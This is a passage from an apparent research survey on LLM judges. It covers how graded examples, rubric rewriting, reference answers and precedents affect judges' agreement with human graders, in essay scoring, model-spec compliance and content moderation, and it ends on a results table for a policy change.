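### Essay scoring with and without examples

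In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on school essays, using two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, as judges. Students wrote the essays for three exam prompts, arguing for an opinion in prompt 1 and responding to a passage in prompts 4 and 6. Human raters had scored every essay on four or five criteria, such as organization and word choice.

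In the plain version, the judge scored each criterion in a separate call. The edited version added some context and three essays with their human scores, one high, one medium and one low. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that merely became stricter or milder after seeing the examples would therefore keep the same tau. The table averages the results over the criteria for each prompt.

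| Essays | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, plain | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (5 criteria) | 0.449 | 0.535 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Prompt 4 (4 criteria) | 0.658 | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Prompt 6 (4 criteria) | 0.575 | 0.620 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

GPT-4o improved significantly on all 13 criteria. Llama improved on two, got worse on three and showed no significant change on the other eight. On word choice in the prompt 1 essays, GPT-4o rose from 0.452 to 0.554 while Llama fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

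GPT-4o was a weaker judge than Llama on all three prompts when neither had examples, but adding examples brought it within 0.01 of the level Llama reached without them. The examples may have given GPT-4o information about how students of that age write that Llama already had, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

The gain may not come from the examples alone, because the edited version also added context. For prompt 1, that context includes a paragraph on how examiners choose anchor papers and an instruction for the judge to rely heavily on them. The choice of examples may also have limited the gain. The high-scoring essay had top marks on every criterion, so it didn't show the judge how an essay can have excellent vocabulary but poor organization.

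The edited version also increased agreement between the two judges on 12 of the 13 criteria. On word choice for prompt 1, for example, the tau between GPT-4o and Llama rose from 0.616 to 0.639, but Llama agreed less with the human raters. Like clearer wording, examples can therefore make judges more consistent with one another without making each of them more accurate.

### The number of examples and their explanations

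Huynh and colleagues also had the judges give each essay one overall score, using either the original scoring guides, which contain 10 to 18 graded essays, or versions with only three. With three examples, GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on prompt 1 and from 0.695 to 0.687 on prompt 4, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on prompt 6. All three changes were significant. Llama's tau changed significantly only on prompt 6, where it also rose.

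The guides for prompts 1 and 4 explain each graded essay's score, but the guide for prompt 6 doesn't. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may matter more than the scores. This would make sense for the borderline dosing reply, where the graders could tell the judge in one sentence what they objected to. However, the prompt 6 rubric was also the only one of the three written for its task, which could explain the difference equally well. An experiment that removed only the explanations would be easy to run and more informative.

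### Examples that belong to other rules

The same study includes a second test, on whether replies follow a user's instructions. Three experts had assessed 250 replies, five for each of 50 instructions. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about the separate requirements in the instruction.

Adding three examples raised the tau for the overall scores from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama. Both gains are fairly large, but neither was significant with so few replies. Examples and context made almost no difference on the yes-or-no questions, where GPT-4o went from 0.464 to 0.471 and Llama from 0.445 to 0.426.

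Huynh and colleagues point to a difference in the examples. The example essays answered the same exam prompt as the essay being judged, and the same rubric applied to both. The example replies followed other instructions, so they came with different yes-or-no questions from the ones the judge had to answer. Using those replies is like showing a judge verdicts on a privacy rule before asking it to apply the dosing rule. The judge can learn the format from those verdicts, but not what counts as breaking the dosing rule.

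GPT-4o's tau depended far more on how much the experts agreed than on the examples. When all three experts gave a reply the same overall score, tau was 0.792 without examples and 0.803 with them. When all three gave different scores, tau was 0.220 without examples and 0.268 with them.

Asking each yes-or-no question in a separate call also mattered more than adding examples. When the judge answered all the questions about a reply in one call, GPT-4o's tau dropped from 0.464 to 0.167 and Llama's from 0.445 to 0.166, because both judges leaned heavily towards "yes". On the essays, Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of 13 criteria and never significantly worse. GPT-4o did better with separate calls on six criteria and with a single call on four. A developer with pass-or-fail criteria should therefore probably separate the calls before working on examples.

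### Strictness and detection

Kendall's tau doesn't measure how strict a judge is, but which replies pass a policy depends on strictness. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested how examples affect verdicts about a written standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers wrote 1,124 questions, such as whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics, to tempt chatbots into endorsing violations. Two of the researchers labelled the replies of four chatbots as upholding the relevant right, undermining it, or doing some of both.

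Four judges then gave yes-or-no verdicts on the 3,356 clear cases. One version of the prompt named principles from the Declaration, and the other added four graded examples, two for each verdict. Each pair had one clear case and one that the annotators had originally labelled as partly both, so the examples gave some information about where the boundary is.

The table shows each judge's results with and without the examples. The leniency column gives the percentage of 711 borderline replies that the judge accepted minus the percentage it called violations.

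| Judge | Violations missed | False alarms | Leniency on borderline replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 112 → 129 | 252 → 215 | −24.6 → −17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 198 → 206 | 195 → 145 | −10.0 → −6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 229 → 258 | 153 → 135 | +5.8 → +17.3 |
| Fanar | 318 → 224 | 16 → 48 | +81.6 → +52.2 |

Without graded examples, Fanar, a Qatari model, missed most violations. The examples made it stricter and made the other three judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Grok, more lenient. Total errors fell slightly for GPT-4o-mini (by 20) and Gemini (by 42), and rose by 11 for Grok. Fanar's counts cover only about 2,200 replies because its safety filter refused about a third of the requests.

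Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly changed how strict the judges were and did little for their ability to detect violations. This is plausible, but their figures don't establish it. With the examples, Gemini raised 50 fewer false alarms and missed only eight more violations. It may have become better at telling acceptable replies from violations, or it may only have become more lenient, clearing many acceptable replies that it had narrowly judged to be violations. The judges also rated every reply from 1 to 9, so testing whether those ratings ranked the replies more accurately after the examples would distinguish these explanations.

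The examples made the judges more consistent with each other. The kappa between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini rose from 0.69 to 0.77, and Fanar's kappas with the other judges rose from 0.26–0.34 to 0.52–0.56. The four examples also shifted every judge's threshold, but the leniency scores still spanned 70 points, down from 106, and the judges' order from strictest to most lenient didn't change. Someone who switches to a different judge therefore can't assume that the same examples will produce the same pass rate.

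### Illustrations and reference answers

A rubric's author can also write an illustration into a criterion, such as "mentions a warning sign, for example vomiting blood". This makes the criterion concrete in a similar way to a graded example, though it doesn't include a scored reply. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such illustrations in a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports. Adding them raised agreement between judges and people by 3–4% when each criterion had two possible verdicts and by 2–3% when it had three.

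In the same study, a language model rewrote each rubric, adding qualifiers and its own examples, and agreement fell by 15–20%. Adding examples is therefore not enough to improve a rubric. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. In the newer experiment by Han and Kim, an editor model clarified only the most disputed clauses and agreement with people barely changed, so a stronger editor with a narrower task may avoid most of this loss of agreement. However, neither editor had access to any human grades, so it's hard to see how either could have identified which details the graders cared about.

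A reference answer also gives the judge a concrete comparison. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much their judge, GPT-5.2, depended on one. The judge scored two pieces of writing for the same task, and they counted how often it gave the higher score to the piece that expert annotators had scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. They then removed parts of the judge's prompt.

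| Judge's prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the reference answer | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference answer hurt the judge's performance more than removing the rubric on all four tasks. On writing from scratch, the judge hardly did better than guessing even with a rubric, which is surprising for such a capable model. The researchers designed the prompt around a reference answer, so it may not have worked well without one, and a rubric written to stand alone might do better. The percentages are also imprecise because each task had only 50 instructions.

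For most policies, a reference answer can't replace a graded borderline case, because it doesn't show how far a reply can depart from it before breaking the rule.

### Rewriting a rubric from graded examples

Instead of showing graded examples to the judge, a developer can use them to find out what the rubric is missing. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. People grade a set of replies, and the developer puts some of them aside for testing.
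2. The judge scores the remaining replies with the current rubric.
3. The developer collects the replies on which the judge and the people disagree.
4. An editor, who may be a person or a language model, reads those replies and proposes a change to the rubric that would correct the verdicts.
5. The judge scores the replies again, and the developer keeps the change only if agreement also improves on the replies put aside in step 1.

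After several rounds, the developer needs another set of graded replies that was not used to choose the changes. Otherwise the final figure will be too optimistic.

The test in step 5 matters because several different changes to the rubric can correct the same verdict. Suppose the judge passes the borderline dosing reply and the graders fail it. The editor might forbid any mention of body size or weight alongside a dose, or forbid favouring one amount within the usual range. Either change corrects this verdict, but they lead to different verdicts on other replies.

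| Reply | Human verdict | Forbid mentioning size | Forbid favouring an amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most adults of your size find that 400 mg works better." | Violates | Violates | Violates |
| "Many people find the higher end of the range works better." | Violates | Complies | Violates |
| "For children, the leaflet sets the dose by weight." | Complies | Violates | Complies |

If the editor saw only the first reply, the other two show that the second change is right. A score mapping fitted to the same grades could raise or lower the judge's scores, but it wouldn't produce a sentence that the policy's owner can read and reject. The new criterion also takes up far less of the prompt than the graded cases it is based on. But the editor has to guess the graders' reason, and a wrong guess that happens to fit the test cases becomes part of the rule.

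### Rubrics that prefer expert writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a version of this procedure to correct judges that preferred machine writing to expert writing. They removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from published papers and had a language model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each served as writer and judge. When the judge picked the better section, it chose the replacement over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. When it scored both against a rubric that a language model had written for the paper, the replacement scored higher every time.

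The researchers then optimized the instruction given to a language model for writing these rubrics. In each round, an optimizer model received the current instruction, the average gap between the scores of human and model sections, and the cases where the human section scored lower. It had to revise the instruction to widen the gap in favour of the human sections, and the wider gap had to reflect real quality. A length limit prevented it from simply adding criteria. The researchers kept the best of the resulting instructions.

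This took only 52 examples from 13 papers, and the researchers held out five of those papers. On the held-out papers, the gap began at −4.2 points, became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. The average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's sections, so most of the reversal came from lower scores for the model's sections.

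The original rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A model that restated the whole paper in its conclusion met many of these criteria, while an author who deliberately left things out lost points. The optimized rubrics reward brevity and selecting what belongs in the section. This preference looks like another of the unwritten conventions that Rao and Callison-Burch suspected were behind their judges' errors, but here the optimizer wrote it into the rubrics.

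However, nobody graded the sections. Li and colleagues assumed the human one was better because an expert wrote it, and they set the optimizer to distinguish human from machine writing. The optimizer was told to avoid superficial signs of machine writing, but it may not have done so. A rubric could produce the same gap between the sections by penalizing habits that are typical of language models but harmless to readers.

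The researchers offer some evidence that the rubrics measure quality. They grouped human papers by how well written they were and compared each group with GPT-5.6's writing. The gap in favour of the human papers was 1.39 for the best group, 0.95 for the middle and 0.37 for the worst, which is the order one would expect if the rubrics track quality. But because even the worst group beat GPT-5.6, either GPT-5.6 writes worse than weak academic authors or the rubrics give text some credit for being written by a human. The human sections also scored higher when the judge was GPT-5.6 instead of Muse Spark 1.1, the model used in the optimization. This rules out a quirk of one judge, but both judges could still share a preference for human writing.

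Li and colleagues also ran small blind tests of a model they had trained with these rubrics. They preferred its writing to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. This suggests that the rubrics reward something readers like, but neither test compared a model with a human author.

Feng and colleagues did make that comparison while building their benchmark. In blind tests, output from GPT-4o and two other models of its period beat professional human writing in 10.5% of cases, so the assumption that experts write better was wrong about one time in ten for those models. Newer models may win more often. A few dozen blind comparisons between the original sections and the model's would have shown how many of the labels were wrong.

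The method also depends on capable models. Muse Spark 1.1 struggled as the optimizer, while Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found rubrics with a positive gap. A good rubric evidently doesn't help a judge that can't recognize the qualities it describes. Even with optimized rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B as the judge still scored model-written text above human-written text, by 0.55 points for stories and 0.39 for encyclopedia articles.

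A policy team could make the same mistake by labelling every reply from its own staff as compliant and every reply from an old chatbot as a violation. The optimizer would find criteria that separate the two groups, and some of those criteria would probably be about tone.

### Rubrics borrowed from similar questions

Some benchmarks need a new rubric for every question, which is a lot of work for experts. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had a language model write the rubrics and gave it example rubrics that physicians had written for other questions in HealthBench. Each example pairs a question with its rubric and includes no graded replies, so the examples show how experts turn a question into criteria.

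A small judge model tested the rubrics by scoring physicians' replies to 300 questions, first with the generated rubrics and then with the physicians' own. The table shows how closely the two sets of scores matched.

| Rubrics the model saw first | Rank correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| 20 from similar questions | 0.495 | 0.374 |
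| 20 from similar questions, with reasoning turned off | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Scores with the physicians' own rubrics | 1 | 0.366 |

Random examples alone removed nearly all of the offset, and similar examples improved the order of the scores a little more. The best result also involved stopping the model from reasoning before it wrote, so the fairest comparison is 0.466 for random examples against 0.495 for similar ones.

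The large offset without examples may arise because the model gives negative weights to criteria that describe good behaviour. One rubric that Dhole and Agichtein print in full concerns a woman in labour at a rural health post. Without examples, the model gave negative weights to five criteria, all of which describe good behaviour. One takes away 5 points if the reply "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so careful replies lose points. In the rubric written with examples from similar questions, only one of the five negative criteria has this fault. If this error is common, much of what the model learned from the examples was to give negative weights to bad behaviour instead.

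Rubrics written with similar examples still missed about 41% of the physicians' criteria, compared with 56% for rubrics written without examples. They also had more redundant criteria. The rubric for the rural health post gives 10 points for advising emergency transfer and takes away 10 for failing to emphasize it, so one omission counts twice. Merging such pairs would easily fix this.

Dhole and Agichtein also found that these rubrics helped judges pick good replies over bad ones. That test was fairly easy, because a model had written the bad replies to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions.

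### Dropping criteria that judges dispute

CalibratedRubric, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2026, repairs rubrics without human grades. According to Han and Kim, it uses agreement between judges to estimate how measurable each criterion is, then removes the criteria that score low. Removing them raised agreement with human labels on the JudgmentBench benchmark. Han and Kim's own method, which also starts from disagreement between judges, produced no such gain.

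One possible explanation is that Han and Kim rewrote the disputed criteria, while Chen and colleagues removed them. Removing a criterion takes its noise out of the total score, and nobody has to decide what it means. Rewriting it commits every judge to one reading, which may not be the graders' reading. But the two teams used different benchmarks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Removing a disputed criterion is a poor option when the rubric applies a policy, because that criterion may be the policy's rule itself. In the weighted dosing rubric, judges would disagree most about "Tells this user how much to take". Without that criterion, a reply that gives the usual dose and then tells the user to take 400 mg scores 5 out of 8, the same as a reply that only gives the usual dose. The filter would also keep any criterion that all the judges misread in the same way, because they would agree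 on it. Human grades on a few replies per criterion would catch that error.

### Criteria that change during grading

All methods that rely on human grades assume that graders apply one standard throughout. Shankar and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, which describes "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they revise those criteria as they grade because they see cases they hadn't considered. This fits Sadler's remark that teachers can sort pupils' work first and describe the differences afterwards.

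For example, a grader might start grading the dosing replies believing that only a direct instruction counts as a recommendation. After 40 replies, she reads the one about adults of the user's size, decides that steering the user counts too, and fails it. If she had earlier passed a reply saying that the higher end of the range works better, the graded set now contains two standards. A judge with both replies in its prompt gets contradictory examples. An editor model that tries to explain both verdicts may conclude that the verdict depends on whether a reply mentions body size, which is the wrong rule from the earlier table.

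Good agreement between graders doesn't rule out drift, because a second grader who reads the replies in the same order might drift in the same way. A more direct check is to have people regrade a sample of the earliest replies at the end, without seeing their first verdicts. If many verdicts change, the graders should write down the revised criterion and recheck the earlier cases it affects before anyone uses the grades to calibrate a judge or rewrite a rubric.

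## Judging policy compliance from written rules and from decided cases

Judging policy compliance differs from judging the quality of an essay or a summary in at least two ways. First, standards can drift while people grade, but a policy's owners also change it on purpose, and a judge that enforces it has to apply the new version. Second, policies have exceptions, so a reply can fit the description of a violation and still be acceptable. If a policy forbids the assistant from recommending doses but lets it repeat one that the user's doctor prescribed, "Take 400 mg tonight" complies only when the doctor prescribed that dose.

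Borderline cases also matter more here, because a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, while grading an essay one level too low is only a small error. The platform usually also has to name the broken rule, since users can't contest a removal or learn from it without knowing the reason. A judge that correctly flags a comment can therefore still get the verdict wrong by citing the wrong rule.

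A policy team can give its judge the written rules, past decisions under those rules, or both, much as courts use statutes and precedents.

### How far judges disagree over written rules

AI companies publish behaviour specifications describing how their models should act. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently judges apply OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole document, a user's request and an OpenAI model's reply. Each request forces a choice between two values. For example, one user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. Each judge called the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted both non-compliant and ambiguous verdicts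 as problems.

Across 5,000 replies, the judges had a Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, of 0.42. The Cohen's kappas in the table can be calculated from the agreement rates and how often each judge found a problem, which was 48.1% for Claude, 36.5% for Gemini and 35.5% for o3.

| Judges | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
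| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.50 |

Claude was the strictest judge, but strictness explains less than half of its disagreement with o3. The two disagreed on 32.5% of the replies, while Claude's flag rate was 12.6 percentage points higher than o3's. These figures imply that Claude flagged about 1,130 replies that o3 passed, and o3 flagged about 500 that Claude passed, so correcting for each judge's overall strictness would not make them agree.

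The judges' explanations show that they disagreed over which clause governed a case, though each clause is fairly clear by itself. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the reply because it contained nothing false, while Claude failed it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. In another, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini passed the refusal under a principle that lets the assistant push back when a request runs against the user's interests, while Claude failed it under an exception for transforming text that the user supplies.

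How a developer combines such judges can greatly change the result. On the requests where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models' replies were judged problematic 9.7% of the time by majority vote. When one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation, not oversights. But they had no human verdicts for comparison, so we can't tell from the kappa which judge was right. They also designed the requests to be hard, so agreement on ordinary conversations would probably be higher.

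Judges can also agree on a reading that defeats the rule's purpose. In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), judges saw one statement from a specification at a time, with examples of replies that follow it and replies that don't. One OpenAI statement tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. The judges marked models as noncompliant for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency that called for it. Ahmed and colleagues fault both the judges, for following the narrow wording over its spirit, and the wording itself. A human enforcer who noticed the problem could have asked the rule's author. By contrast, the researchers found it straightforward to evaluate a statement requiring refusals to be brief, typically one sentence, since a reader can see how long a refusal is.

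### Rewriting rules and fixing how judges read them

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed two remedies from law for disagreement among judges applying the same rule. They first measured that disagreement by having five open-weight models judge real chatbot conversations against each of 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, at least one dissented in more than 85%.

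These numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat. With five judges, a single dissenter breaks consensus, so if each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, about half of the cases would lack consensus. Some of the rules are also extremely vague. One of the two worst requires a reply to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit, which seems hard to apply to a question about spreadsheet formulas.

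The first remedy was to tell all the judges how to read the rule. The researchers wrote 12 instructions based on principles that courts use to interpret statutes, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of the text or following its broad purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here *p* is the share of judges who find a violation. Entropy is 0 when the judges are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

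On the five most disputed rules, average entropy was highest or nearly highest when no instruction was given. Instructions therefore generally reduced disagreement, though many did so for a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user and only a few for the rule about humanity's benefit. The narrow and broad readings sometimes lead to opposite verdicts on the same reply, so whoever chooses the instruction is deciding part of the policy.

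The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. In one version, a small language model proposed ten revisions per round, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy. The table paraphrases the best revisions of five rules and gives their average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
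| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize reducing global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize reducing long-term risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

Disagreement almost vanished, but all the verdicts came from one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, which applied the rules under each of the 12 instructions. The experiment doesn't show that different models would agree on the revised rules.

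The first three revisions also turn a duty into a ban. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it breaks the original rule if the rule is read literally, but it complies with the revised versions. Few everyday conversations involve torture, so much of the improvement may come from settling these irrelevant cases. Most of the seven people who compared the texts saw no substantial change in meaning. A rulemaker who wanted active opposition to torture would probably disagree, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. Han and Kim's clarified clauses had a similar weakness, since they made judges agree more on news summaries without bringing their verdicts closer to people's.

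*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) introduces VERISPEC, which searches a specification for inconsistencies before any judge applies the rules. People then validate what it finds. This could help with clauses that conflict, as in the slang case, but someone still has to decide which clause should take precedence.

### Adding precedents to the rules

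In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested how much precedents add to written rules. Their judges were Jev, which Rao and Callison-Burch also tested, and Laya, an open-source alternative. Both pick an answer from a list without writing out any reasoning, so a moderator can see which rule the judge chose and how confident it was, but not why it chose that rule.

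For each new comment, the software retrieves the five most similar past comments and the decisions on them. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The judge then receives the rules, these precedents, or both.

The first benchmark, PluRule, pairs comments from the same Reddit discussion. One comment in each pair broke a named rule of its community, and the other counts as compliant. Exact accuracy counts a verdict as correct only if the judge names the broken rule or correctly finds no violation. A judge that never found a violation would score 50%. The table shows results on 2,829 test pairs with a shortened prompt (the paper's "Jev-compact"), which was used so that both judges received the same text. In every condition, the judge could also answer "no rules broken".

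| Information | Rules it can choose | Jev: exact accuracy | Jev: broken rule named | Jev: compliant comments cleared | Laya: exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | All | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% | 35.8% |
| Precedents only | Those in the precedents | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 47.3% |
| Both | All | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| Both | Those in the precedents | 58.2% | 28.7% | 87.6% | 49.3% |

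Jev is most accurate when given precedents alone, but this condition also limits the answers it can choose. Without the list of rules, a judge can choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that one of the retrieved comments broke. Suppose a comment breaks the rule against spoilers, and its five precedents are two cases of self-promotion and three acceptable comments. The judge can answer only "self-promotion" or "no rules broken", and both are wrong. Compliant comments are easier to judge correctly because there are fewer wrong answers to choose from. According to the paper's breakdown by type of rule, the right answer was available for only about 42% of violations. Jev's accuracy rose because it cleared more compliant comments, even though it identified fewer of the broken rules.

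The first and third rows give the cleaner comparison, because the judge can always choose any rule in both. Adding precedents raised Jev's exact accuracy by 5.2 points, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 6.0. Jev identified the broken rule for 43.9% of violations, up from 35.3%, and cleared slightly more of the compliant comments. Laya gained only 1.4 points and still identified the broken rule for 6.3% of violations.

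Even with both kinds of information, Jev barely beat a judge that never finds a violation, and it wrongly flagged more than a third of compliant comments. The task is also hard for other models. In the benchmark's published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when given the comment without the surrounding discussion.

Precedents helped Jev more in the six largest communities, which have more past decisions to draw on. Its exact accuracy there rose by 12.4 points, and the share of violations for which Jev named the rule rose from 37.1% to 62.3%. Laya's accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

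The second benchmark, HateModerate, covers 41 rules in Facebook's hate-speech policy. About 59% of its 3,302 test sentences violate the policy. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures, shows how many acceptable sentences Jev wrongly flagged.

| Information given to Jev | Exact accuracy | Broken rule named | Acceptable sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
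| Rules only | 29.4% | 27.6% | 68% |
| Precedents with rule names | 50.9% | 44.1% | 39% |
| Precedents with arbitrary codes | 52.5% | 40.7% | 30% |
| Rules and precedents | 51.6% | 54.3% | 52% |

Adding precedents to the full list of rules raised exact accuracy by 22.2 points. In the third row, the researchers replaced the rule names with meaningless codes, so Jev had no written description of the policy. It still separated violations from acceptable sentences better than in any other condition, so it evidently learned a good deal from the decided cases alone. Jev identified more of the broken rules when it had the written rules as well, but it also flagged more acceptable sentences. A platform would have to decide whether missing broken rules is worse than flagging acceptable sentences.

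Precedents did more than change Jev's strictness. The human-rights experiment by Raad and colleagues left open whether strictness was all that changed. On posts from the social network Bluesky, with no written policy, five precedents raised Jev's AUC, which doesn't depend on its threshold, from 0.893 to 0.936. On a set of tweets, it rose from 0.789 to 0.816. Laya also improved on Bluesky, but its AUC on the tweets fell from 0.800 to 0.702, so a team would need to test its own judge to know whether precedents help.

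### Deciding cases by vote

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, go further and remove the written rules altogether. Their system moderates posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote, in four steps:

1. An extraction model, NoteCap, reads the post, including any images, video and speech. It copies out suspicious passages word for word and adds the main claim, the topic and subtopic, and the type of expression, such as a complaint.
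2. An embedding model converts this record into numbers, and the software retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000.
3. Each case has its own similarity threshold. It votes for its label only if the new post is at least that similar to it.
4. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case qualifies to vote, the post goes to a person.

The thresholds stop loosely related cases from deciding the outcome. The researchers set each one by checking how different values affected the detection of violations and the number of false alarms. Cases with only implicit signs of risk get higher thresholds, so they count only for close matches.

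In an invented example, a user has mentioned a prescription, and the chatbot replies, "Your doctor prescribed 600 mg, so take 600 mg with food." The software retrieves four precedents. The last two columns give each precedent's label before and after a policy change that lets the chatbot repeat a prescribed dose.

| Precedent | Similarity | Threshold | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
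| "Your doctor prescribed 400 mg, so take 400 mg." | 0.93 | 0.85 | Violates | Complies |
| "Your prescription is for 500 mg, so take that tonight." | 0.90 | 0.85 | Violates | Complies |
| "At 60 kilos you should take 400 mg now." | 0.82 | 0.80 | Violates | Violates |
| "The usual adult dose is 200 to 400 mg." | 0.74 | 0.80 | Complies | Complies |

The fourth precedent falls below its threshold and isn't counted. The reply is a violation by three votes to none under the old labels, but it complies by two votes to one under the new ones. If moderators relabel the first precedent and overlook the second, the reply is still a violation, by two votes to one.

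No language model takes part in the vote, which makes repeat runs very consistent. In five runs on 5,000 posts, the five most similar cases never changed for any post. When general-purpose models replaced NoteCap for the extraction, those cases changed for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and on whether the posts were safe. These runs don't show whether two posts that make the same point in different words would get the same verdict.

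Much of the accuracy also comes from the extraction step. In a balanced test, the system caught 85.2% of unsafe posts with NoteCap and 64.6% when it compared embeddings of the raw posts. NoteCap was trained on 100,000 annotated posts, so the paper's term "training-free" applies only to later policy changes. Moderators can see how the system reached its verdict by reading the cases that voted and the stored reasons for their labels. In this test, however, the verdict is a level of risk, not the name of a broken rule.

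### New cases and new communities

A written rule applies from the day a platform adopts it, but precedents exist only after someone has enforced it. PluRule's coverage figures imply that about half of the test violations broke a rule with no example in that community's training data. A judge with only precedents cannot name such a rule, however good its retrieval. Precedents also tended to help less where they were scarce. With a longer prompt, adding them raised Jev's accuracy by 9.3 points in the largest group of miscellaneous rules, where the retrieved cases included the right rule for 63% of violations. For rules against reposts, the retrieved cases included the right rule for 12% of violations, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

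CaseLaw needs a large library for the same reason. Its macro F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases and 83.8% with 40,000. The library also needs a balance of labels. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the score fell to 69.3%, because the common label could win votes just by having more cases. Most platforms have many more acceptable posts than violations, so they would have to choose cases deliberately instead of storing every decision moderators make.

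Written rules are easier to move to a new community because the developer only has to replace the text. Jev's rules-only result on PluRule roughly indicates how well this works, since it covers many communities and uses no past decisions from any of them. Jev named the broken rule for 35.3% of violations, which is not very accurate.

Researchers have largely not tested whether precedents from one community work in another. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved PluRule precedents only from the same community as the case being judged. They cite Crossmod, an earlier system that used moderation decisions from many Reddit communities to help moderators in communities with few records of their own, but they didn't test this approach themselves. Lu and colleagues report precision of 87% to 90% and recall of 90% to 92% on comments from three Reddit communities, but they don't specify where the case library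 for this test came from. If each community supplied its own cases, the result shows that the method works in several communities, but doesn't show whether one community's decisions work in another.

Borrowing precedents from another platform is risky because its rules may differ. A forum for pharmacists, for example, might allow members to recommend doses for particular patients. A consumer chatbot's judge that retrieved the forum's decisions would apply the wrong standard, and close similarity between the cases would make the mistake more likely.

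### Changed rules

The main test of CaseLaw is a policy change. Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, and 20 expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. Lu and colleagues then introduced four exemptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. One covers factual discussion of a particular person that doesn't generalize to all men or women, and another covers personal feelings without antagonism, such as regret over a missed relationship. Of the 50,000 posts, 40,000 went into the library, and 5,000 each were used for validation and testing.

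The table gives each method's average recall over the four risk levels. Precision followed almost the same pattern.

| Method | Original policy | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot: policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Few-shot: retrieved examples with the old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
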